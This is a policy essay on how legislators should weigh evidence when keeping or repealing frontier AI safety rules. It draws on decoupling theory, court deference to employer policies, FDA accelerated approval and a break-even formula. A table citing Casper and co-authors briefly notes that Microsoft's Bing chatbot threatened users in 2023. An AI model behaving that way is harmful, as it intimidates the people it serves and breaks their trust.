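The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt the offices, policies and programmes society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. This explains why an organisation might display a procedure it barely uses.

When a general procedure doesn't fit a particular case, staff who followed it strictly would get less done, and managers who inspected closely would create a record of failures. Managers therefore leave the formal structure in place, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid checking whether the work matches the structure. Meyer and Rowan call this *decoupling*. They observed that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often cooperate because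 they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

Decoupling should be most common where an organisation's output is hard to evaluate. A school can teach badly for years because its results are harder to judge than a factory's bolts, which customers stop buying if they are bad. By this reasoning, preventing AI catastrophes is about as prone to decoupling as any activity could be. But Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory without measuring how often decoupling happens, and they took no position on whether it makes organisations less effective overall.

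Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the idea to regulation. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of her work that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant. Many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how managers treated people, but others were *symbolic compliance*, which meets a rule's visible requirements without changing the conduct it aims at. For example, an employer might appoint an affirmative action manager but give her no authority over hiring.

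In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman found that grievance procedures for nonunion employees grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983. She also cites a small survey in which about a third of companies with at least 100 employees had such a procedure in 1984, up from 10–15% in 1979.

However, some visible steps are difficult to take. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research finding that agreements in which government contractors accepted goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased those groups' numbers in management, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little and may have done harm. The contractors had promised a result that someone could check, and they expected to be held accountable for it. The claim that visible steps are easy to take therefore holds for documents,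 such as a safety framework, but much less for costly decisions, such as delaying a release.

### Judges who accepted the paperwork

The best evidence that appraisers reward what they can see comes from American courts. Edelman's theory of *legal endogeneity* holds that companies' own ideas of compliance eventually shape what judges think the law requires. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the mere existence of a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. They did so most readily when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent.

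In one of these cases, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaints policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged flaws in the policy but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and counted it in the employer's favour.

Krieger and colleagues used the same sample to estimate how this deference was related to the plaintiff's result. They counted the structures that a judge relied on without examining whether they worked, and controlled for the type of case, the court and the plaintiff's characteristics. Each such structure cut the plaintiff's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, almost as much as a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate, which cut them by about 70%. A plaintiff with an otherwise average 43%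 chance of winning would fall to about 20% if the judge accepted a structure without examining it, and to about 19% if the judge examined and approved it.

The researchers could not establish that deference caused these defeats, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its policies only to justify the decision. But the association was strongest for liberal judges, who were generally more sympathetic to plaintiffs, and it persisted in rulings where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. These patterns suggest that later justification is not the whole explanation. Employers who read the opinions would learn in either case that a policy protects them, so the cause may not matter much for entrenchment.

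Courts also deferred more to these structures as the structures became less informative. Suppose that early on, 60% of fair employers have a grievance procedure and only 20% of unfair ones do. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a procedure is moderate evidence of fairness. Once every company's lawyers recommend one, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and the ratio falls to about 1.06. Yet in the district courts, the share of opinions involving deference rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

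Legislators who judge frontier AI rules could make the same mistake on a larger scale. In the earlier illustrative figures, developers publish frameworks under 98% of working rules and 90% of useless ones. If 30 of 100 rules work, a legislature that kept every rule under which developers published would keep about 29 that work and 63 that do not. If it kept only the rules under which a developer had delayed a release because of a test result, it would keep 9 that work and three or four that do not, but it would discard 21 that work. The mechanism standard therefore entrenches useless rules mainly when people accept easy steps, such as publishing a framework, as proof that the mechanism is operating.

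### Whether audits are a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, doubts that sending someone to check, as Illinois will, is a sufficient remedy. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), he argues that political demands for accountability have led to far more auditing than auditors can properly carry out. An auditor usually can't observe quality directly, so she examines the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then arranges its work to leave records that she can check. Staff spend time on the records, the auditor finds them in order, and the public takes her report as assurance about quality that she never observed.

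An Illinois auditor could easily confirm that a developer held every meeting its framework requires, and that someone signed every form, without learning whether anyone at those meetings would have stopped a dangerous release.

Power's thesis is hard to test, since a critic can call almost any audit a ritual. Maltby (2007) rejects it outright in a working paper called *There is no such thing as an audit society*. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power suggests that auditing keeps expanding despite criticism from academics and practitioners because people who work with audit trails become disposed to produce more of them. He also qualifies his thesis, saying that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even support them.

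What auditors find depends heavily on what they examine and whom they work for. The state auditors who checked New York City's enforcement of its hiring law found far more potential violations than city officials had. They were independent of both the employers and the city department, and they reviewed the companies again instead of relying on the department's conclusions.

### Defenders and displaced alternatives

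An ineffective rule can last longer when people have a reason to defend it. Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the way a policy creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Under a frontier AI rule, these groups would include compliance staff, auditors, the officials who run the reporting system and the legislators who took credit for the law. In employment law, Krieger and colleagues describe lawyers who assured companies that internal procedures would protect them from liability, and then made the same argument to judges.

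Developers may also defend a rule that requires little of them. A company that already publishes a framework loses almost nothing under a law requiring one, and it can point to that law when somebody proposes a stricter one. The success of modest bills, which CSIS documented, fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that legislators find modest bills easier to agree on.

Frontier AI rules have stronger opponents than most paperwork requirements do, though, including the federal task force and some investors. They could just as well remove a useful rule as a useless one, because they don't choose which rules to oppose based on their measured effects.

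The evidence on whether a rule displaces alternatives is mixed. SB 53 has not stopped California from considering stricter measures, and it looks more like a first step than a substitute for them. Within a year of its taking effect, Newsom's experts and OpenAI had both called for a stronger law, and New York and Illinois had added to its approach. However, much of the pressure in California came from a highly publicised attack, and a rule could displace alternatives much more easily in years without such an event. The new measures would also add to the existing documents without replacing them, so even a successful reform might leave an ineffective duty in place.

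A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would displace other rules most completely. If the law's framework duty did nothing, no state could try something better, and researchers could not make the comparisons between states that might have revealed the problem.

### Drugs admitted on a surrogate

American drug regulation shows how often provisional judgements become permanent. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an *accelerated approval* programme for drugs that treat serious conditions with an unmet medical need. The FDA approves a drug based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, if it considers that effect "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the FDA can withdraw the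 approval. The programme comes close to judging drugs by their mechanisms first and requiring evidence of outcomes later.

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, researchers at Harvard, studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that after more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, which the researchers defined as longer survival or better quality of life. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), a summary of their journal article, reports that 41% had failed to show either and 15% had no results yet.

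The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval. These percentages correspond to 20 indications with a demonstrated benefit and 29 conversions, so the agency converted at least nine without a demonstrated benefit. Of all 48 conversions of cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023, 60% again relied on surrogates, most often how long patients went without their cancer growing. In one case, the FDA granted regular approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative. Cliff pointed out that when the agency converts an approval, it gives up significant leverage to withdraw the drug or ensure that further trials finish on time.

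A drug without a demonstrated benefit may still work. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that the researchers used only confirmatory trials, and that larger studies with longer follow-up might have found benefits. In slow-growing cancers, later treatments can also obscure a drug's effect on survival. In the nine or more conversions, the FDA stopped requiring an answer about whether the drug worked, so some of them may not be false retention.

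Withdrawals from the FDA's programme took years. Of the 46 indications, 22% were withdrawn, and according to AACR the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for those approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of that fall may be due to the study's timing, because it took place less than 9.9 years after the 2017 approvals and could not have counted equally slow withdrawals among them. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined approvals based on trials without a control group. By August 2025, 23 of the 161 American approvals of this kind had ended in withdrawal, after an average of 5.0 years and in one case after 10.1. Another 67 still awaited confirmation, and 18 of these were past their trial deadlines.

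A late confirmatory trial is a bad sign for the drug being tested. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 indications converted to full approval, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. Manufacturers have less reason to hurry when their drug is likely to disappoint, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime.

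### What early access gained

The programme has also saved lives, as the FDA intended. Many people with AIDS could expect to die before a trial of survival ended, and patient advocates pressed the agency for more flexibility. The FDA therefore approved several early HIV drugs based on patients' CD4 counts, and later ones based on the amount of virus in the blood. The CD4 count was a poor surrogate for survival, but trials later showed that some of these drugs prolonged life, especially in combination. If the FDA had waited for that proof, it would have withheld them from dying patients.

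Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated these costs and benefits for 90 indications and about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They modelled what patients gained by receiving the drugs before regular approval.

| Effect of early access, 2012–2022 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Life years gained | 76,164 |
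| Share of those years due to three approvals | 68.4% |
| Patients whose drug improved survival for their indication | 45.3% |
| Patients whose drug later lost its approval for their indication | 17% |
| Extra cost to Medicare | $20.1 billion |

The average gain was about five months per patient, but a few drugs for lung cancer and melanoma produced most of it. The figures come from a model that extrapolates from trial results, so they are less certain than a count of deaths. They still show that a programme can keep many weak drugs and be worthwhile because a few work very well. Nobody could have confidently identified those few when they were approved.

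Congress has since made the programme stricter without abolishing it. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes an FDA spokesperson as saying recent changes let the agency withdraw such approvals more quickly when appropriate. Entrenchment was therefore partly reversible, but reversing it took three decades of experience and trials that measured survival.

Frontier AI rules lack most of what made that correction possible. None of the four requires anyone to run a confirmatory study of the rule itself, and researchers have no equivalent of survival curves to compare. The FDA had thousands of patients and the legal power to demand trials, yet it converted at least nine of 46 approvals without a demonstrated benefit. Legislators are unlikely to do better with a disclosure duty unless they set an expiry date for it in advance. The comparison is too harsh on AI rules in one respect, because a manufacturer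 earns money for as long as its drug stays on the market, whereas most developers earn nothing comparable from a reporting duty.

### When paperwork changes conduct

Structures created for show sometimes begin to work. Meyer and Rowan noted that people who publicly commit to a structure often also commit to "making things work out backstage". An engineer hired to run a safety office that her employer created for show may take the job seriously, recruit others who do, and become hard to ignore. Outsiders can also hold a company to statements it never meant to act on. If the attorney general persuades a court that OpenAI's assurances about testing were deceptive, every developer will have a reason to make its conduct match its documents, or to write less ambitious documents. Companies that can weaken a framework without saying so can escape this pressure more easily.

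The strongest reply comes from research on *management-based regulation*, under which the state requires companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to reduce them, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a result. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who developed the concept, argued that it suits problems where companies differ greatly and officials can't easily measure the result. SB 53 closely fits this model. There is evidence that rules of this kind have reduced harm, so they are not always symbolic. Lori Bennear compared manufacturing plants in American states that required pollution prevention planning with plants in states that didn't. Releases of toxic chemicals fell more where the law required planning, even though it did not generally require plants to carry out their plans.

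Bennear's finding shows that a duty to plan can work, but it supports framework duties only weakly. A plant manager can measure how much solvent escapes and often saves money by wasting less of it, whereas a developer can't measure how much its framework lowers the risk of catastrophe and may lose revenue by following it. Bennear also had data on many plants and a comparison group. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the improvement might reflect changes in reporting rather than in releases, but this would bias the comparison only if planning laws changed how plants reported.

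Companies can manipulate outcome data too, including the releases they report themselves. If a law penalised developers for every recorded intrusion, a manager could stop looking for intrusions and move risky tests to a contractor. Accelerated approval was supposed to prevent such evasion by requiring a clinical result, but manufacturers often ran confirmatory trials that measured another surrogate, and the FDA often accepted them. A legislature that switched from judging frameworks to counting incidents would still need someone with access to the developers' logs to find out how developers had counted them.

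## How useful rules are discarded for lack of data

A legislature that rejected every rule that lacked outcome evidence would keep few useless rules, but it would also lose rules that work. Nobody can detect a rule's effect on rare disasters in time to decide whether to keep it. If legislators treat the missing proof as proof that the rule has no effect, they will repeal it or never pass it, and people will suffer harm that it would have prevented.

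The claim about detection is sound for catastrophes, because a study with a dozen developers in each group would need about 390 years to reliably show a halving of the risk. It is weaker for more common harms, such as intrusions by AI models. The claim about harm holds only for rules that work. If a rule halved each of twelve developers' yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of catastrophes over ten years would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. If the rule did nothing, delaying it for ten years would cause no extra deaths and would avoid the paperwork.

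### When missing proof passes for proof of no effect

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes this mistake in medicine. Researchers often call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, but many such trials are too small to find one. Of 71 "negative" trials published in a leading journal in 1978 and 1979, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference.

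One later trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the difference the researchers considered worthwhile was real, they had a 5% chance of getting a significant result, the same chance as if the treatments were identical, at the usual threshold. The lack of a significant result was therefore no evidence for or against that difference, but the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

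Mistakes like this can delay a treatment that saves lives. When researchers pooled 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, they found that the drugs cut deaths after a heart attack by 22%. Only five of the trials had statistically significant results on their own. Altman and Bland say the lack of significance in the other nineteen led to a long delay before doctors appreciated streptokinase's value.

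A study that finds no effect is some evidence against one, and that evidence is stronger when the study was more likely to detect an effect. The legislator who gives a rule a 0.30 probability of working should lower it to 0.08 if a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect finds nothing significant. With the same illustrative risks of 0.5% and 1%, a study comparing twelve developers under the rule with twelve outside it for ten years would have roughly a 7% chance of detecting the difference. If that study found nothing significant, her probability should stay at about 0.30, and she would be wrong to cite the study as a reason for repeal.

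Advocates of the outcome standard need not treat missing evidence as proof that a rule is useless. They can accept that the rule may well work and still say that its backers have not met their burden of proof. The legislature would discard a working rule either way, but people who believe they have shown a rule to be useless are also likely to stop looking for evidence.

Altman and Bland give some support to both standards. They think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment without evidence in its favour, but they question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction on public health. A frontier AI rule may have side effects, as a new treatment may, but it also resembles a public health measure because individuals can do little to protect themselves from the hazard. However, the public health examples, such as pesticide residues in drinking water, concern whether a hazard is real.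 Altman and Bland do not discuss how much evidence a remedy needs.

### Why the available evidence may be biased

The fullest reply to demands for evidence in AI policy is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They value evidence but think that too high a standard leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks, because the evidence that reaches them is biased. They mainly discuss evidence about risks, so the right-hand column of the table extends each bias to evidence about rules.

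| Source of bias | Example from Casper and his co-authors | What it could do to evidence about a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose selectively | Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023 | Developers announce the releases they delayed but not the warnings they ignored |
| Some effects are hard to measure | Training can stop a model from insulting a group, but subtler prejudice remains | Officials count documents because they cannot observe decisions |
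| Some disasters have no precedent | The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded | Legislators mistake a few quiet years for success |
| Researchers come from similar backgrounds | Western work on fairness focuses on race and gender, and can miss caste | Evaluators overlook effects on people unlike themselves |
| The field prizes performance | A review of 100 prominent papers found that they overwhelmingly valued how well systems perform | Researchers study what a rule costs in progress more than what it prevents |
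| Industry is close to research | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 biggest contributors of papers to a leading conference in 2023 | Researchers with industry ties are slower to support costly rules |

They apply the last point to the seventeen researchers who called for science-based policy in 2024. Their article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. Its publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

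These biases can also work in a rule's favor. Industry influence could help block a useful rule that burdens companies, but it could also help keep a useless rule that burdens them little.

### Substantive and process rules

Casper and his co-authors distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the understanding that legislators lack.

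SB 53 consists mostly of process rules. The version of New York's bill that reached Governor Hochul included a substantive rule, a ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A process rule can also enforce a substantive limit. If a developer's framework promises not to release a model above some threshold, SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise, although the developer chose the threshold itself.

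The three writers propose fifteen process goals for producing evidence:

- Governments would set up institutes to research risks and evaluate AI systems.
- Developers would register their frontier models. They would also document each model's intended behaviour, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
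- Officials would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report substantial incidents, and the law would protect and reward whistleblowers.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen, and the United States met one by having an AI safety institute. California has since adopted versions of several, including published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

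Their argument is strongest as a claim about the value of information. A legislator who doesn't know how dangerous frontier models are may do well to adopt a process rule that helps her find out before she considers a ban. But this works only if the rule imposes little burden and produces information that she would not otherwise have and that could change her decision.

### Whether process rules are cheap and informative

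Casper and his co-authors say that registering models will make some companies do paperwork the regulators never intended, but they call this burden "practically negligible". They also argue that documentation is generally far less burdensome than substantive limits, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures. These claims are plausible, but they give no figures for staff time, delayed releases or legal advice.

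Existing commitments also weaken the case for the rules' benefits. If developers would do something anyway, a law requiring it adds little burden and changes little. The benefit then has to come from binding reluctant developers, making private documents public, or stopping companies from abandoning their promises. The revisions Zhu traced show that stopping companies from abandoning their promises matters, but SB 53 still lets developers weaken their frameworks.

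Opponents have not measured the costs well either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for working out what SB 53 costs a dozen developers.

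Companies can also comply with process rules symbolically. Casper and his co-authors expect outside scrutiny to prevent this, because developers have a reason to take care if a court may compare their documents with their rivals'. However, none of the seven jurisdictions in their survey gave courts that power. They also quote advice to companies not to write down dangers that an opposing lawyer could use, and infer that developers will suppress such records unless the law requires them. Even with a legal duty to keep records, developers would still fear lawsuits and could ignore dangers.

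The claim that process rules produce information is about their mechanism, and people can check it long before they can measure any effect on catastrophes. For a rule to produce information, it has to cover the event, the developer has to notice and report the event, and officials have to learn something new from the report. If a law covers half of serious incidents, developers report 80% of those, and half of the reports contain something new, officials learn from one serious incident in five. That might still justify a duty that is easy to meet, but it is much less than readers might expect from a rule described as "evidence-seeking".

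Early evidence suggests that incident-reporting laws have poor coverage. California's officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limitations in the European duty too, and argues that regulators must interpret it in light of its purpose to prevent similar incidents from going unreported. Its other examples of the risk of underreporting are an incident at the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. These gaps show that the particular duties were badly drafted or are hard to apply. They don't refute the case for process rules in general, because legislators could widen the duties, but requiring reports doesn't guarantee that a law will produce information.

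Even a reporting duty that worked perfectly would mostly produce evidence about risks, so supporters can't promise that process rules will eventually meet the outcome standard.

Some critics fear that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. That is a good answer if the information is sound, but a legislature could also tighten the law in response to a rise in incident counts caused only by better reporting.

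### What the tobacco record can show

Demands for proof have delayed action before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and his co-authors set this testimony beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) recounts how the tobacco industry spent decades producing studies that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run its campaign of denial and delay. After leaving, he called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

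This is good evidence that an industry can use demands for proof to delay regulation it knows is justified. A company facing a costly rule would ask for more evidence whether or not the rule worked, so legislators can learn almost nothing about the rule from the company's request.

The comparison between smoking and AI catastrophes fails in an important respect, because the harm from smoking had already been measured. By 1965 researchers had compared death rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. People who asked for more evidence were refusing to accept these findings. There are no deaths from AI catastrophes to count, so someone who asks for evidence may be pointing to a real gap. The comparison is closer for intrusions by AI models, which have happened.

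Hiscott acknowledges that the comparison with tobacco is also limited because some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their products, whereas tobacco companies denied them. She suggests that these leaders may do so to persuade regulators to rely on them for guidance. If so, the companies' influence would lead more to weak rules that they helped design than to a refusal to regulate.

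The tobacco dispute was also mostly about whether smoking kills people, not whether warnings on packets reduced smoking, so we can learn little from it about how much evidence to demand for a particular remedy. The example is also selective, because people remember the cases in which sceptics were wrong. A doctor who had asked for proof before prescribing encainide in 1987 would have been right.

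### The case against acting on speculation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most careful argument on the other side. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Extinction through AI has no comparable record and no reliable theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

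Those judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, even under generous assumptions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives any event less than a 1% chance.

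They add the political principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The burden of evidence therefore falls on those who want restrictions. They advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader added that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. This seems right. The objection does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom, but that principle is a view about who should bear the burden of proof, and uncertainty alone does not establish it.

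In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor do support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they use the term "evidence-seeking policies" themselves. They think greater transparency helps reduce risk however AI develops. They therefore agree with Casper and his co-authors on most of SB 53, and disagree mainly about substantive rules, such as limits on releasing models. Both sides assume that disclosure rules produce useful information, but the gaps in reporting in 2026 give reason to doubt it.

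Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets a higher bar for measures that restrict conduct before harm has occurred, burden companies for what malicious users do, or bypass normal lawmaking. To show the damage such measures can do, they describe American restrictions on encryption. The government imposed export controls, proposed secret access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and commerce. They also describe a 1995 bill whose first draft would have criminalized sharing any bomb-making information online. Congress later passed a version limited to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

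Both were substantive restrictions, so they support the view that such rules need stronger evidence, but they are weak evidence against a duty to publish a safety plan.

But process rules can do political damage. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the drawbacks of early regulation appear immediately, while the benefits come later and are hard to notice. Advocates who raised alarm about AI-made pathogens lost credibility when studies found limited risk from the models of the time. SB 1047 failed and left an organised opposition that Leicht expected to be more effective next time. He thought advocates would have done better to focus on building government institutes, the first of the fifteen goals.

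Events since then have only partly supported him. The opposition was not strong enough to stop three states from passing frontier AI laws within two years of his article, although those laws were milder than SB 1047. Leicht also admitted that his argument would be less persuasive if AI's dangers grew in sudden jumps instead of smoothly.

### Bills that failed or shrank

Politicians blocked or tried to override several AI measures in 2025 and 2026, but they seldom cited a lack of evidence that the measures would work as the reason. Utah's House Bill 286 is the clearest case of a rejected frontier AI bill. According to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), its provisions were all process rules that would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of risk assessments, and would have protected whistleblowers.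 PYMNTS reported that the bill applied only to models trained with the most computing power, capped penalties at $1 million and passed its committee unanimously.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah's senate majority leader a letter opposing HB 286. The one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It mentions no evidence of risk and no evidence that the bill would not work. The bill did not pass. This may have reduced safety only slightly, because California already imposed similar duties on the same large developers, though Utah's bill would have added child-protection plans.

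The closest thing to an argument from evidence came in the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes it as focusing on demonstrable harms and expressing scepticism about rules that add compliance burdens "without clear payoff". Requiring a clear payoff is closer to judging rules by their outcomes than requiring demonstrable harm, which concerns the risk. Frontier AI rules would fail the payoff requirement if "clear" meant measured. But the framework only made recommendations to Congress and did not override any state law by itself.

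Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which was not a frontier AI rule, before the act's effects were known. xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Legal pressure explains the change at least as well as a lack of data does.

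In Congress, the main argument for overriding state AI laws has been uniformity. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, is narrower than that ban. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent review.

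The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Casper and his co-authors would call most of these process rules, so the bill would restrict states in the area where missing evidence is supposed to be a reason to act. As introduced, it could have stopped California from adopting the audits and wider reporting duty that Newsom's experts recommended, regardless of the evidence for them. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast noted that the full text had not yet been released.

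## Weighing the two errors and fixing conditions for review

Keeping a useless rule and discarding a useful one are both mistakes, but they rarely do equal harm. If a legislature can estimate the two harms, even roughly, it can work out how confident it needs to be that a rule is useful before keeping it. For a light disclosure duty, the required confidence may be as low as 5%, though it rises quickly if the duty blocks something better.

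### The break-even rule

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the rule works
- *B*, the harm it averts if it works
- *C*, what it costs developers and the state, whether or not it works
- *D*, the value of the better rule it displaces

*B*, *C* and *D* have to be in the same unit and cover the same period. A legislature that keeps the rule can expect to avert harm worth *pB*, and it gives up *C* + *D*. It should therefore keep the rule if

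*pB* > *C* + *D*, which is the same as *p* > (*C* + *D*) ÷ *B*

Suppose *B* is 20 and *C* is 1. If no better rule is in prospect, *D* is 0 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. The legislator who gives the rule a 0.30 chance of working expects a benefit of 6 for a cost of 1, so she should keep it. Now suppose that a stricter law, worth 18 after its own costs, would certainly pass if the rule did not exist but has only an even chance of passing while the rule remains. *D* is then half of 18, or 9, and the threshold rises to (1 + 9) ÷ 20, or 0.50. Her estimate is still 0.30, which is now below the threshold, so she should repeal the rule.

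The threshold depends on the size of the loss from each error. Keeping a useless rule loses *C* + *D*, and discarding one that works loses *B* − *C* − *D*. When nothing better is in prospect, *D* is 0 and these losses are 1 and 19, so she should accept a high risk of keeping a useless rule. When *D* is 9, both losses are 10, and she should keep the rule only if it is more likely to work than not.

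*D* is easy to overlook, and legislators can change it through how they draft a rule. In SB 53, the California Legislature allowed the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, so a better federal rule could replace the state's without a repeal. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, has a similar clause, though the federal rule would also have to require independent audits. But the Illinois act also makes regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state, which prevents Chicago from trying a better rule.

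### A single bar for every rule

The strict outcome standard does not depend on *B*, *C* or *D*. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If it reports an effect, the legislator's confidence rises from 30% to about 87%. If she insists on such a study, she in effect refuses every rule she is less than about 87% sure of, whether it requires a one-page form or lets officials shut down a company's models.

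With *B* at 20, a threshold of 0.87 would be right if *C* + *D* came to about 17.4. Keeping a useless rule would then be nearly seven times as bad as discarding one that works. For the light duty with no rival, wrongly discarding it is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. For catastrophes the threshold is higher still, because no such study could finish in time, so even a rule she was 99% sure of would fail to meet it.

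The mechanism standard can produce the opposite error because it leaves out *D*. If every developer has published a framework and the legislator's confidence is 0.32, she might keep the duty because she can see its steps being carried out. With *D* at 9, she would give up 10 for an expected gain of 6.4.

### Unknown benefits, enormous benefits and harmful rules

Nobody knows *B*, but the legislator only needs to judge whether it exceeds (*C* + *D*) ÷ *p*. If her confidence *p* is 0.30, *C* is 1 and *D* is 0, the threshold is about 3.3, so her estimate of 20 could be nearly six times too high without changing the decision.

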